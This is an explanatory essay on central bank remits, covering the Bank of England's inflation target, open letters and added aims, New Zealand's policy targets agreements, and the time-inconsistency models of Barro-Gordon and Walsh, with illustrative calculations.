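Britain moved from a range to a single number sooner. *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (Harrison and Waldron, 2026) gives the sequence of targets: first a range of 1 to 4 per cent for retail price inflation excluding mortgage interest, set in October 1992, then 2.5 per cent on the same index from June 1995, and 2 per cent on the Consumer Prices Index since 2004. A target number means little without the name of its index. The move from 2.5 to 2 per cent was not a half-point tightening, because the consumer index covers different items, averages prices differently and usually gives a lower rate.

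John Healey, the Chancellor, kept the 2 per cent figure in the remit of 28 October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026), he described the target as symmetric and applying at all times, and noted that the conflict in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices. Both phrases are standard. Reeves (2024) used them in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* and set out what they require. "Symmetric" means that inflation of 1 per cent is as much of a miss as 3 per cent. "At all times" means that the Bank cannot suspend the target during a recession.

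The same remit nevertheless allows inflation to leave the target temporarily. The two statements are consistent because the target is forward-looking. It governs where the Monetary Policy Committee is steering inflation, and the committee may bring inflation back more slowly when a fast return would cause "undesirable volatility in output". Two further allowances date from 2013. The committee may tolerate a temporary miss to avoid adding to a risk to financial stability, though the Bank's other tools are the first defence against such risks. After an exceptionally large or lasting shock, it may face a harder choice between bringing inflation back quickly and protecting output. Unlike New Zealand's 1990 agreement, the remit has no list of excusable events with half-point triggers.

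Harrison and Waldron, who work at the Bank, express this discretion as a formula. They suppose that the committee tries to keep the following loss small, now and in future periods:

loss = (inflation − target)² + λ × (output gap)²

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without straining its capacity. Lambda (λ) is the weight the committee puts on stable output compared with stable inflation. The remit has been read as implying that λ is above zero without fixing its value.

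An example with invented numbers shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a shock adds 2 points to inflation, and each 1 per cent of lost output takes half a point off. A committee with λ at 0.25 would accept output 2 per cent below potential and inflation of 3 per cent. With λ at 1, it would accept output 0.8 per cent below potential and inflation of 3.6 per cent. A committee that cared only about inflation would hold it at 2 per cent and lose 4 per cent of output. The remit discourages the last choice but is compatible with either of the other two, though their effects on employment would be quite different.

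The remit also sets no deadline for getting back to target. *The New UK Monetary Arrangements* (Bean, 1998) called the first remit an incomplete contract because Brown had specified a number without saying how quickly the Bank should correct a miss. Charles Bean, an academic economist who later joined the committee, worried that the Bank might correct misses so fast that output would swing too much.

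Critics now make the opposite complaint. Ormerod (2026), in *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, objects that the Bank did not expect to bring inflation under control until 2028, eight years after it was last below target, and that eight years is a very generous "medium term". His count is too harsh, since he notes that inflation was below target, at 1.7 per cent, in September 2024. But his point about the wording is fair, because a remit with no time limit gives no basis for judging whether the Bank is being too quick or too slow.

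In Britain, the committee still distinguishes between direct and second-round effects in its reasoning. Harrison and Waldron apply the distinction to energy prices. They suggest that the committee should mostly ignore the direct effect on petrol and household bills, partly because it may have passed by the time higher interest rates take effect. If firms pass higher energy costs on to other prices, the committee should respond in the usual way. If wages and expectations start to rise with prices, it should respond more strongly, with a lower λ. Caygill and Brash reached much the same answer in 1990 but wrote it into the contract, so outsiders could hold the Reserve Bank to it. The British approach can handle a shock that nobody listed, but the public has to rely on the committee's account of what it is ignoring and why.

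### The duty to explain

Britain makes up for this discretion by requiring explanations. The Governor must explain a miss in an open letter if it passes a threshold of 1 percentage point. Under Reeves's remit, "the thresholds do not define a target range", so inflation of 2.9 per cent, which met New Zealand's target of 0 to 3 per cent, is a miss of 0.9 points in Britain, even though it doesn't require a letter.

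The letter must cover five matters, which HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists for the October 2026 remit:

1. Why inflation has moved away from the target, and where it is likely to go next.
2. What the committee is doing about it.
3. How long the committee thinks the return to target should take.
4. What trade-off it has made between inflation and swings in output.
5. How its approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy.

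The third and fourth items fill the gaps that Bean found. The Chancellor does not set a deadline or a value for λ, but after a large miss the Governor has to publicly state a deadline and defend something like a value for λ. The letter could most easily become vague on the fourth item, since a Governor can describe a trade-off without putting numbers on it.

The Governor publishes the letter with the minutes of the committee's next meeting, so that members have time to agree on a strategy. If the inflation figure comes out after a meeting has begun and before its minutes appear, the letter is due within seven days. If inflation is still more than 1 point from the target three months later, the Governor writes again. The Chancellor replies to each letter and confirms, in the words of the 2024 remit, "whether an appropriate balance has been struck". Harrison and Waldron see the reply as the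 government's chance to give more direction.

ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) reports that the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that the open letter is relatively uncommon internationally. Under New Zealand's 2002 agreement, the Reserve Bank gave its explanation in its regular policy statements, and no minister had to answer it. But the Reserve Bank had to explain a miss when it forecast one, whereas the Governor of the Bank of England writes only after the figure has come out.

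### The letters

No Governor had to write an open letter for almost ten years. Mervyn King sent the first in April 2007, after consumer price inflation reached 3.1 per cent in March. Letters then became common. The Bank of England's list of correspondence shows exchanges on inflation in June, September and December 2008 and in March 2009, as the three-month rule required. After a calmer spell, inflation jumped from 2.0 per cent in July 2021 to 3.2 per cent in August, and HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2021) followed in September. Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022.

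The letters of 2025 follow the same pattern. In June, Bailey (2025) reported inflation of 3.5 per cent for April. In September, Bailey (2025) explained inflation of 3.8 per cent, and in December, Bailey (2025) wrote about October's 3.6 per cent. The next letter, Bank of England (2026), concerned inflation of 3.3 per cent in March 2026, caused mainly by energy prices.

| Date of letter | Figure that triggered it | Newest figure on that date |
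|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2025 | 3.5 per cent (April) | 3.4 per cent (May) |
| 18 September 2025 | 3.8 per cent (July) | 3.8 per cent (August) |
| 18 December 2025 | 3.6 per cent (October) | 3.2 per cent (November) |
| 30 April 2026 | 3.3 per cent (March) | 3.3 per cent (March) |

The Governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters again in September 2026, as the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) records. Inflation in August was 3.1 per cent, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026).

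Letting the committee meet first delays the letter. The table shows that all three times in 2025, a newer inflation figure had come out by the time the Governor explained the old one. The difference was large in December, when inflation had already dropped by 0.4 points. The delay is probably worth it, since the Governor could say little about strategy in a letter written the day after a bad figure.

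A published letter also leaves a record that outsiders can check. The Chancellor's reply of September 2025, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), repeats the Bank's August forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0 per cent in September and fall to 3.6 per cent by the end of the year. Bailey (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Committee*, later reported that inflation had peaked at 3.8 per cent and was 3.4 per cent in December, both 0.2 percentage points lower than the Bank had forecast.

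The Chancellor's replies are less impressive than the letters they answer. In each of the four cases in the table, the Chancellor replied on the same day. Officials presumably share drafts, and a reply prepared before the letter is public is unlikely to contain an awkward question. In the April 2026 reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), the Chancellor begins by acknowledging the Bank's forecast of 3.1 per cent for the second quarter and 3.3 per cent for the third. Replying a week or two later would give the Treasury time to disagree and Parliament time to comment first.

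One of the 2025 exchanges also shows why a threshold needs a rule about faulty data. The Office for National Statistics found that an error over vehicle excise duty had overstated April's inflation by 0.1 points. The Chancellor noted in her June reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), that this made no difference because the corrected figure of 3.4 per cent was still far enough from the target to require an explanation. If the published figure had been 3.1 per cent, the Governor would have had to explain it only because of the error.

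### Where to set the threshold

Brown's threshold of 1 point was a round number, and economists expected inflation to cross it often. ABC Money reports that Bean estimated in 1998 that inflation would be more than 1 point from the target perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of the time. If inflation follows a normal distribution centred on the target, the 40 per cent figure means that 20 per cent of readings are more than 1 point above it. The top 20 per cent begins 0.84 standard deviations above the centre, so the standard deviation is 1 divided by 0.84, or about 1.2 points. For the 60 per cent figure, the top 30 per cent begins 0.52 standard deviations above the centre, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

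On those figures, inflation would have been outside the threshold in 48 to 72 months of each decade. If the misses had come in long runs, with the Governor writing every three months, he would have written about 16 to 24 letters. In fact, the first miss came in the 118th month after Brown set the remit. A rate of one miss in 118 months implies a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points.

Monthly figures for annual inflation overlap heavily, so they are not 118 separate tests. But even if each year counts as one test, the chance of ten years without a miss would have been about 0.6 per cent on Bean's lower estimate and far less on his higher one. His estimate was too high for that decade. Harrison and Waldron point out that shocks that raise inflation and lower output were rare between 1993 and 2007, and they also credit inflation targeting and the Bank's independence. The two explanations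 are hard to separate.

Large shocks returned after 2007. But the recent run of letters differs from what Bean described, because inflation has mostly stayed above 2 per cent rather than scattering evenly around it. If the standard deviation were 0.4 points, as in the first decade, inflation centred on 2 per cent would be outside the threshold in about one month in eighty. If the centre drifted up to 3 per cent, inflation would be outside it in half of all months. When letters arrive every quarter and all concern inflation that is too high, the Chancellor should ask whether the centre has moved, which is a more serious problem than a series of unlucky months.

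If inflation crosses the threshold too often, the letters become routine. The Governor repeats much of the previous explanation, journalists lose interest, and the Chancellor has little reason to think hard about the reply. A committee tired of writing letters might also raise interest rates just to get inflation below 3 per cent sooner, accepting a larger loss of output than it otherwise would.

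If inflation almost never crosses the threshold, the public rarely sees the committee defend its trade-offs, and the first letter may look like an admission of failure even when the miss is ordinary. Smaller misses can also go unexplained for years. If inflation were 2.9 per cent every year for a decade, the Governor would never have to write to the Chancellor, yet prices would be about 9 per cent higher than if the Bank had hit its target.

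A government can first choose how often it wants a letter to be due, then set the threshold to match. For a letter to be due in about one month in ten, the threshold should be about 1.6 standard deviations from the target. That would have been 2 points on Bean's lower figure, but under 0.7 based on inflation in the first ten years. Brown's 1 point lay between the two, and no drafter in 1997 could have known which was right. Reviewing the threshold at fixed intervals would make it easier to correct. A second trigger would catch small but persistent misses if, for example, the Governor also had to write whenever average inflation over three years was more than half a point from the target.

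## Ranking the aims and limiting their number

Even a central bank with a single inflation target has to decide how much lost output to accept to meet it. Governments usually want other things from the bank too, such as more jobs, faster growth, affordable houses or lower carbon emissions. A minister who adds one of these aims also has to say what happens when it conflicts with stable prices, and a few words of drafting determine the answer.

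### Equal, secondary or only considered

The minister can make the new aim an equal objective, which leaves the experts to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other. New Zealand did this with employment between 2019 and 2023. A secondary objective is weaker, because the experts pursue it only as far as the primary objective allows. Britain's 1998 Act creates one by putting the words "subject to that" between price stability and the government's economic policy. The weakest form is a duty to consider, which British officials call a "have regard". The experts must take the matter into account, and often report on it, but they do not have to achieve anything.

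The Monetary Policy Committee's decision in February 2026 shows the difference. The committee voted 5–4 to keep Bank Rate, the interest rate it sets, at 3.75 per cent, and the minority wanted 3.5 per cent. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation had been 3.4 per cent in December, but the Bank expected it to fall to around 2 per cent from April. Growth was subdued and the labour market was weakening.

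Suppose the committee had forecast that the lower rate would put 20,000 more people in work. (The forecasts here are invented, and a quarter-point cut would probably have a smaller effect on inflation than the one in the right-hand column.)

| Status of employment | Either rate brings inflation to 2.0 per cent | The lower rate leaves inflation at 2.2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal objective | The committee should cut | It may cut or hold, depending on how it weighs jobs against inflation |
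| Secondary objective | It should cut | It should hold |
| Duty to consider | It may cut or hold, but must show that it considered jobs | It should hold, and must show that it considered jobs |

Real decisions are less clear-cut, partly because the remit lets the committee return inflation to target slowly. A member could therefore vote for the cut in the right-hand column by arguing that the extra 0.2 points would be temporary. The two aims also often support the same decision. In February the Bank was weighing the risk that high wage and price rises would persist against the risk that weak demand would take inflation below 2 per cent. A member who worried about weak demand could vote for a cut on inflation grounds alone. The ranking matters most after something like an energy shock, which raises prices and reduces output at the same time.

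### New Zealand adds aims and takes them away

Labour won New Zealand's election in November 1999, and Michael Cullen became Treasurer, the minister who signed the policy targets agreement. Within three weeks he and Don Brash had agreed on a new one. *New Policy Targets Agreement* (Cullen and Brash, 1999) announced one significant change. While pursuing price stability, the Reserve Bank would "seek to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate". Cullen wanted to avoid a repeat of the mid-1990s, when the rising dollar hurt exporters. Brash said he had not asked for the clause but welcomed it, because it made explicit how monetary policy had been developing.

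The clause limits how the Bank may pursue price stability and adds no separate goal. It is very hard to breach, because the Bank decides which swings are "unnecessary" and the agreement gives no measure of instability. The agreement, which Scoop published in full, mentions employment only as one of the benefits that stable prices should bring.

Employment became a separate aim in March 2018, when Grant Robertson, the finance minister in a new Labour-led government, signed an agreement with Adrian Orr, the incoming Governor. It required monetary policy to contribute to "maximum sustainable employment", roughly the highest level the economy can maintain without pushing up inflation. In MSC NewsWire's *New PTA requires Reserve Bank to consider employment alongside price stability mandate* (2018), Robertson says that the single focus on prices had generally served the country well, but that the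 economy and monetary policy had changed since 1989. He also cites the United States, Australia and Norway as countries that gave their central banks both aims. The 1989 Act still made price stability the primary objective, so Orr described the agreement as a bridge to the coming law. Parliament then put employment alongside price stability in the Act.

The two objectives were equal in law, but outsiders could check only the inflation objective, which had an index and a target range. The employment objective had neither, and the Bank had to estimate the maximum sustainable level of employment itself, so it was setting part of the standard for its own performance. Orr also noted that many forces besides monetary policy determine how many people can find work.

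House prices rose quickly after the Bank cut interest rates during the pandemic, and in early 2021 Robertson also required the committee to assess how its decisions affected the government's policy of supporting more sustainable house prices. He did not give the committee a house-price target, and a simple calculation shows why one would have been a mistake.

Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent, inflation is 2 per cent and house prices are rising by 10 per cent a year. Each one-point increase in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and house-price growth by 2 points. To slow house-price growth to 4 per cent, the committee would have to raise the rate to 7 per cent, which would reduce inflation to 0.5 per cent, below New Zealand's target range. No interest rate would give both 2 per cent inflation and 4 per cent house-price growth.

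In *Getting the right directions*, Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, draws on the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that policymakers need at least as many instruments as targets. He adds that when objectives multiply, the tools and governance have to change too. He gives the example of 2013, when Britain wanted the Bank to guard against financial crises and created a separate Financial Policy Committee for this purpose. A secondary objective needs no instrument of its own, because the experts pursue it only with whatever freedom the primary objective leaves them.

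Robertson had put the house-price duty among the remit's objectives, where people could easily mistake it for a target. The duty moved to the committee's charter in June 2023, which corrected this.

The employment objective was removed in December 2023, after a National-led government took office, leaving price stability as the committee's only economic objective. Employment remains in the remit as one of the variables in which the committee should avoid unnecessary volatility. New Zealand thus returned to the kind of clause that Cullen and Brash wrote in 1999, with employment added to the list of variables. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand explains the change by saying that putting inflation first will make the target more credible. In June 2026 the Bank still listed the December 2023 remit as current.

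The changes of 1999, 2018 and December 2023 each came within six months of a change of government, but the inflation range has stayed the same since 2002 under governments of both main parties. New Zealand's politicians largely agree on how much inflation they want but disagree about what other aims the Bank should have.

### Growth and climate in the British remit

A British Chancellor can add an aim without going to Parliament by changing how the yearly remit letter describes the government's economic policy. In March 2021 Rishi Sunak used this power to add an aim on climate change. The growth the Bank was to support now had to be environmentally sustainable and consistent with the move to a net zero economy, one that adds no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere overall.

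Later Chancellors changed the emphasis. Hunt (2023), in *Monetary Policy Remit*, gave the objective as "strong, sustainable and balanced growth" and mentioned net zero only in a list of strategies for achieving it, next to energy security. A year later Reeves kept climate in the list but made the entry broader, with a transition to a "climate resilient, nature positive and net zero economy". Her list also included making the financial services sector larger and more competitive internationally. Most of these items describe what the government itself intends to do through taxes, investment and regulation, and an interest rate has little effect on them. (The Treasury's letter to the Financial Policy Committee, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), has a longer list of priorities still.)

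Growth then became more prominent. The 2025 letter called it "the central mission" of the government. ABC Money reports that in October 2026 John Healey made growth and higher living standards central to the government and said that it wanted "broad-based and resilient growth". He also described price stability and financial stability as prerequisites for growth. On that view, the Bank helps growth mainly by meeting its inflation target, and the new wording adds little to what it must do.

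Ministers have said much the same in Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England* (2026) records a March 2026 question about whether the government would expand the remit to include growth and the overall health of the economy. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied that the government had no plans to change the remit and that the Bank already had a secondary objective to support economic policy.

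### The argument over a longer list

In November 2023 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee argued that the added aims were blurring the Bank's remit, and recommended that the Treasury prune it. When the House debated the report in May 2024, a member of the committee called the response to its recommendations "somewhat defensive" (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). According to the same debate, the former Chancellor George Osborne had compared the accumulated "have regards" to a Christmas tree. David Roberts, who chaired the Bank's governing body, had pointed out 31 of them to the committee.

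That number overstates the burden on the people who set interest rates. Roberts was counting for the whole Bank, which also supervises banks and insurers, and many of the 31 presumably concern that work. But the committee had good reason to worry about experts' attention, because time they spend on a matter they cannot influence is time they don't spend on inflation. The public may also come to expect results that the Bank cannot deliver.

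The government answered that the ranking already protects price stability. According to Parallel Parliament, its minister told the House that the law makes price stability the committee's primary objective. This is legally correct, but it doesn't explain why the lower-ranked items are worth having. The Treasury did not shorten the list. Hunt's remit had four strategies, and Reeves's a year later also had four, with longer entries.

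The Bank has been more guarded. In December 2026 it told MPs that they should preserve the essential principles of the framework and improve its machinery where that served the long-term public interest, ABC Money reports. Supporters of a shorter remit and supporters of the present one could both agree with this. The Bank's caution is understandable, because the government writes the remit and the Bank would be lobbying over its own instructions if it took a side. The MPs will have to take a clearer position, because the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) asks directly whether the changes to the remit since 1997 have been beneficial.

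Some critics go further than the Lords and link the longer list of aims to high inflation. In *Time to restore true independence to the Bank of England*, City AM commentator Jonathan Eida complains that the Bank has to pursue several objectives that sometimes compete, and notes that inflation had been at or below target in only three months since July 2022. That record is poor, but it doesn't show that the extra aims caused it. Inflation also surged in countries whose central banks had different mandates, and a war and a pandemic are likelier causes than a line about net zero in the remit.

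The case for a wider list starts with the side effects of monetary policy. Higher interest rates hurt some people more than others, and a central bank that buys corporate bonds makes borrowing cheaper for the companies it chooses. If elected ministers say nothing about these effects, unelected officials will follow their own preferences or pretend that they have none. Critics of the European Central Bank have made this complaint about its neglected secondary mandate. Castañeda and Romero describe the same democratic problem in *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, though they don't ask for a longer remit. They point out that few voters could name a member of the British committee other than the Governor, let alone remove one at an election.

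How much a secondary aim matters depends on how much freedom the experts have left once they have dealt with inflation. According to ABC Money, the Bank has written that the remit can be read as allowing almost complete discretion when inflation is close to target and shocks are small. If so, ministers have a strong case for saying how the Bank should use that discretion. When a large shock has pushed inflation well above target, the Bank has much less discretion for a secondary aim to guide.

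A long list of aims gives that guidance poorly, however. Reeves ranked price stability above everything else but did not rank the items below it. If an investment-led boom raised both growth and carbon emissions, the committee could not tell from her remit which mattered more. The officials would have to choose, and could defend either choice by quoting the remit. One clear secondary aim would give a minister more democratic control over the Bank's discretion than several unranked ones.

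Ministers also have to check whether the Bank is serving the added aims, and they have been unwilling to do so. Parallel Parliament's *Economic Growth* (2025) records a question to the Chancellor about how effectively the committee was delivering long-term growth and speeding up the move to net zero, the aims in Reeves's remit. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, answered that the government does not comment on the conduct or effectiveness of monetary policy. That rule is sensible for interest rates, where a minister's comment might look like pressure, but the government set these aims, and if it will not assess progress towards them, the Bank can neglect them without consequence. The open letter does not cover them, because only a miss on inflation triggers it.

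People have often interpreted official reviews of a central bank's mandate as attacks on its independence, according to the University of Essex's *Reassessing the independence of the Bank of England* (2023). A minister could face that suspicion for trying to shorten the list of aims as well as for trying to lengthen it.

### Did any added clause change a decision?

The climate clause did change one. The Bank had been buying corporate bonds since 2016 to help lower borrowing costs. In November 2021, after its remit changed, it announced that it would favour the bonds of companies doing more to cut their emissions. The scheme was small, at about £20 billion compared with £875 billion of government bonds, and in February 2022 the committee decided to sell all the corporate bonds. The clause therefore affected the Bank's purchases for about three months. It had an effect because the Bank could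 support the economy equally well whichever companies' bonds it bought, much as either interest rate met the inflation target in the middle column of the table above.

It is much harder to find an interest-rate decision that an added clause changed. Brash raised New Zealand's Official Cash Rate from 5 to 6.5 per cent in the first five months of 2000, soon after he had promised to avoid unnecessary instability. He might have raised it faster without the clause, but his statement that the clause described existing practice suggests otherwise. Orr similarly pointed out in 2018 that the Bank had long considered employment in its interest-rate decisions. In his view, the new agreement required the Bank to account for this openly.

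The house-price clause seems to have had no immediate effect on interest rates. The committee kept the Official Cash Rate at 0.25 per cent for seven months after the clause took effect, although house prices were rising by more than 20 per cent a year. It began to raise the rate in October 2021, by which time inflation above 3 per cent was sufficient reason to do so.

Employment is the most important case and the least clear. When the committee raised the rate to 5.5 per cent by May 2023, employment was still an equal objective, but the committee judged that it was above its maximum sustainable level. Raising rates therefore served both objectives, so the increases do not show whether the employment objective restrained the committee. Policy did not visibly change when the objective was removed. The committee held the rate at 5.5 per cent for eight more months and began to cut it in August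 2024, as inflation came down. The objective might have delayed the first increase in 2021. To find out, a researcher would need meetings at which the two aims conflicted and members recorded which one had decided their vote.

Britain had a conflict of this kind in November 2026. Eight days after Healey's letter on growth, the committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4 per cent. CBI (2026), a statement from the employers' organisation, said that the energy shock would push inflation above 4 per cent early in 2027 and that interest rates were already weighing on activity. The growth wording did not prevent the rise, as "subject to that" requires. The committee had waited some time before acting, perhaps partly to protect output, but the remit's separate passage on output volatility already allowed such a delay.

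### When to refuse a new aim

A remit is overloaded when the experts can defend two opposite decisions by quoting different lines of it. Another warning sign is wording that changes with each minister while the decisions stay the same, because the minister is then probably writing for a political audience. Ministers should also worry if they cannot tell whether the body has met an aim, or if the body has to report regularly on something it cannot change.

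Before adding an aim, the drafters can ask:

1. Can the body affect the outcome noticeably with the tools it has?
2. Does another part of government have a better tool?
3. What should the experts do when the new aim conflicts with the primary objective?
4. What evidence would show that they had neglected it?

The drafters should answer the third question with a specific decision, as in the table on the February vote. If ministers cannot agree on what the experts should do in that example, the experts will have to settle the disagreement later.

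Employment is a reasonably good aim by these criteria. Interest rates affect it for a year or two, and its conflict with inflation is familiar enough for ministers to say which should come first. It works better as a secondary objective than an equal one because nobody can measure its maximum sustainable level with confidence. House prices are a weaker candidate because planning law and taxes are better tools for making houses affordable. A duty to report on them is enough, and New Zealand adopted this approach in 2023 after two years with the duty in the wrong document.

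Whether a remit should include net zero depends on the tool it covers. Swati Dhingra, a member of the British committee, has warned that higher interest rates "cannot address the underlying shortage of energy or food" caused by climate change, as BusinessGreen's *Climate risks 'no longer peripheral' to inflation and monetary policy* (2026) reports. The committee already has to study climate shocks because they affect inflation, so it doesn't need a climate aim to do so. When choosing corporate bonds, however, the Bank can favour cleaner companies without giving up anything on inflation. A Chancellor who wanted a climate clause could therefore apply it to the Bank's choice of assets but not to interest rates.

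## Whether the arrangement has worked for central banks

The case for delegation rests on a government's temptation to break its promise of low inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this temptation in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built a simple model of it in 1983 that shows what an agreement with a central bank has to achieve.

### Why a government ends up with too much inflation

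Suppose that each year a government tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

loss = ½ [λ(y − y* − k)² + π²]

Here π is inflation measured from the government's ideal rate, y is output, and y* is normal output, which the economy produces when inflation is as expected. The government would like output to be higher than normal by k, perhaps because taxes and monopolies hold normal output down, or because an election is near. As before, λ is the weight on output relative to inflation.

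Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

Expected inflation, πᵉ, is the rate that workers and firms had in mind when they agreed on wages. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of it. The number a is the extra output from each point of unexpected inflation.

The government chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. Putting the second equation into the first and finding the value of π that makes the loss smallest gives:

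π = λa(k + aπᵉ) / (1 + λa²)

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, this becomes π = (4 + πᵉ)/3. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does best by choosing 1.33 per cent, which raises output by 1.33 per cent. Once people learn to expect 1.33 per cent, the government chooses 1.78, and once they expect that, it chooses 1.93. Inflation settles at 2 per cent, where people's expectations are correct. In general, it settles at π = λak, and output returns to y*.

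| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| It breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People know that it will break the promise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The government would have a loss of 4 instead of 6 if it kept its promise. But in any single year it gains by breaking the promise, and everybody knows this. Economists call the problem time inconsistency.

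The result holds only if k is above zero. Alan Blinder, a former Vice Chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected in 1998 that real central bankers do not try to push output above normal. If k is zero, λak is also zero, and the problem disappears without any contract. The formula Harrison and Waldron use for the Bank of England has no k. A government can therefore solve much of the problem by giving control of interest rates to people who do not face election and telling them to aim for normal output. It could bring the problem back by asking them for more growth than the economy can sustain.

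### Walsh's contract and the New Zealand version

The American economist Carl Walsh proposed a different remedy in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). In his model, the central banker shares the government's preferences, including its wish for extra output, but has a contract that deducts a fixed amount for each point of inflation. If the penalty equals λak, which is 2 in the example, the banker's best choice becomes π = πᵉ/3. The only inflation rate that people can then correctly expect is zero. The penalty offsets the temptation to inflate without lowering average output.

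Kenneth Rogoff had suggested in 1985 that governments appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than they do. Walsh's contract works better when the economy suffers a shock. Suppose a drought would otherwise cut output by 3 per cent. A banker under Walsh's contract lets inflation rise to 1 per cent, which limits the fall in output to 2 per cent. A government able to keep its promises would choose the same outcome. A banker with no contract and half the government's concern for output (λ = 0.25) produces inflation of 1 per cent in a normal year. In the drought year, inflation is 1.6 per cent and output is 2.4 per cent below normal, both worse than under the contract.

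The drawback is that officials have to know λ, a and k to set the penalty. If they think k is 6 when it is really 4, they set the penalty at 3 instead of 2, and inflation averages 1 point below what the government wants.

Lars Svensson showed in 1997 that a target can have the same effect as the penalty, but only if it is lower than the inflation the government wants. In the example, a government that wanted 2 per cent inflation would have to set a target of 0. If it set a target of 2 per cent, and the central banker shared its wish for extra output, inflation would be 4 per cent. In this model, setting the target at the desired rate does not remove the bias unless something else changes the central banker's incentives or aims.

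New Zealand's agreement changed the Governor's incentives. According to McDermott and Williams, it grew out of the employment contract between the minister and the Governor, and the 1989 Act made clear that the Governor could lose the job for "inadequate performance". Don Brash was at first surprised that the agreement would be with him rather than with the Reserve Bank. He recalled the minister explaining that the government could not realistically fire the whole Bank or even its board, but could certainly fire him.

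The resemblance to Walsh's contract was limited, however, because that contract penalises the banker for every point of inflation, while a New Zealand Governor faced no penalty for inflation inside the range. Suppose k were 6, so that a Governor with the government's preferences would produce inflation of 3 per cent. If he were certain to be dismissed for exceeding 2 per cent, the top of the range, he would hold inflation at 2 and have no reason to aim for the middle. Dismissal was also uncertain, because ministers had to decide whether a miss was the Governor's fault.

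The arrangement was tested in June 1995, when bad weather raised the price of fruit and vegetables and took underlying inflation to 2.2 per cent. McDermott and Williams report that inflation then stayed at the top of the range, or slightly above it, for the next few years. This fits the example of a Governor whose only penalty is dismissal, but a simpler explanation is that the Bank made mistakes. It was slow to see how fast the economy was speeding up in 1992 and 1993, and it relied too much on the exchange rate to hold prices down. Its forecasts were also nearly always too low, which supports this explanation.

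The government never dismissed Brash. It reappointed him in 1998, and he stayed until 2002. The government widened the target range in 1996, and the Bank began to describe the target as one it would constantly aim for but could not meet every quarter. It had learned that keeping inflation within such narrow limits would probably cause large swings in output.

Dismissal was too severe a sanction for the kind of miss that was likely to happen. It would have been absurd to remove a Governor over a 0.2-point miss linked to vegetable prices. Under Walsh's contract, the charge for a small miss would have been small, and a government could have collected it without a crisis. In New Zealand, the penalty in practice was having to explain the miss in public.

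The Governor also had some control over the evidence, because the Bank itself measured the shocks that excused a missed target. McDermott and Williams, who both worked at the Bank, admit that deciding what to exclude became harder and that the method exposed the Bank to accusations of manipulating the result, though few people made them.

Such contracts also need a government willing to enforce them. A minister who would gain from a burst of inflation has little reason to punish the Governor for it. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, suggest why ministers might want a strict central bank anyway. In their model, voters compare an incumbent whose ability they can judge with a challenger whose ability they cannot. A strict central bank helps the incumbent because it limits the inflation that a mediocre incumbent would cause and does less to cushion the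 economy against a challenger's mistakes.

Their evidence comes from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. Leaders were 7.5 percentage points more likely to win re-election where the central bank's legal mandate for price stability was one standard deviation stronger. The two economists warn that this does not prove cause and effect. They also expect governments to press for looser policy before elections, even after choosing a strict central banker. Before the 1982 midterm elections, Ronald Reagan and his team pressed Paul Volcker, who ran the Federal Reserve, at least once not to raise interest rates, but Reagan reappointed him in 1983. Publishing the goal makes it harder for a minister to loosen it quietly, but does little to stop private pressure over the next decision.

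### Comparing countries with and without targets

Inflation fell in New Zealand and Britain after they adopted targets, but it also fell elsewhere. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, Ball and Sheridan (2005) compared seven OECD countries that adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation fell by more in the countries with targets. But Ball and Sheridan point out that those countries had started with higher inflation, and unusually high inflation tends to fall whatever a country does.

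This can mislead. Suppose inflation starts at 7 per cent in the countries that adopt targets and 4 per cent in the others, and every country closes three-quarters of the distance to 2 per cent. Inflation falls by 3.75 points in the first group, to 3.25 per cent, and by 1.5 points in the second, to 2.5 per cent. The targets seem to have lowered inflation by an extra 2.25 points, although they had no effect. Ball and Sheridan therefore allowed for each country's starting point when they compared improvements, and found no evidence that targets improved inflation, output or interest rates.

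This is a serious objection to the simple success story, because governments often adopt targets when inflation has been bad, as New Zealand did. But failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Geraats, a Cambridge economist, used simulations to argue that such tests lack the statistical power to detect an effect even if targeting has worked well. With only seven countries on one side of the comparison, they could easily miss a benefit of half a percentage point a year, which after 30 years would leave prices about 14 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

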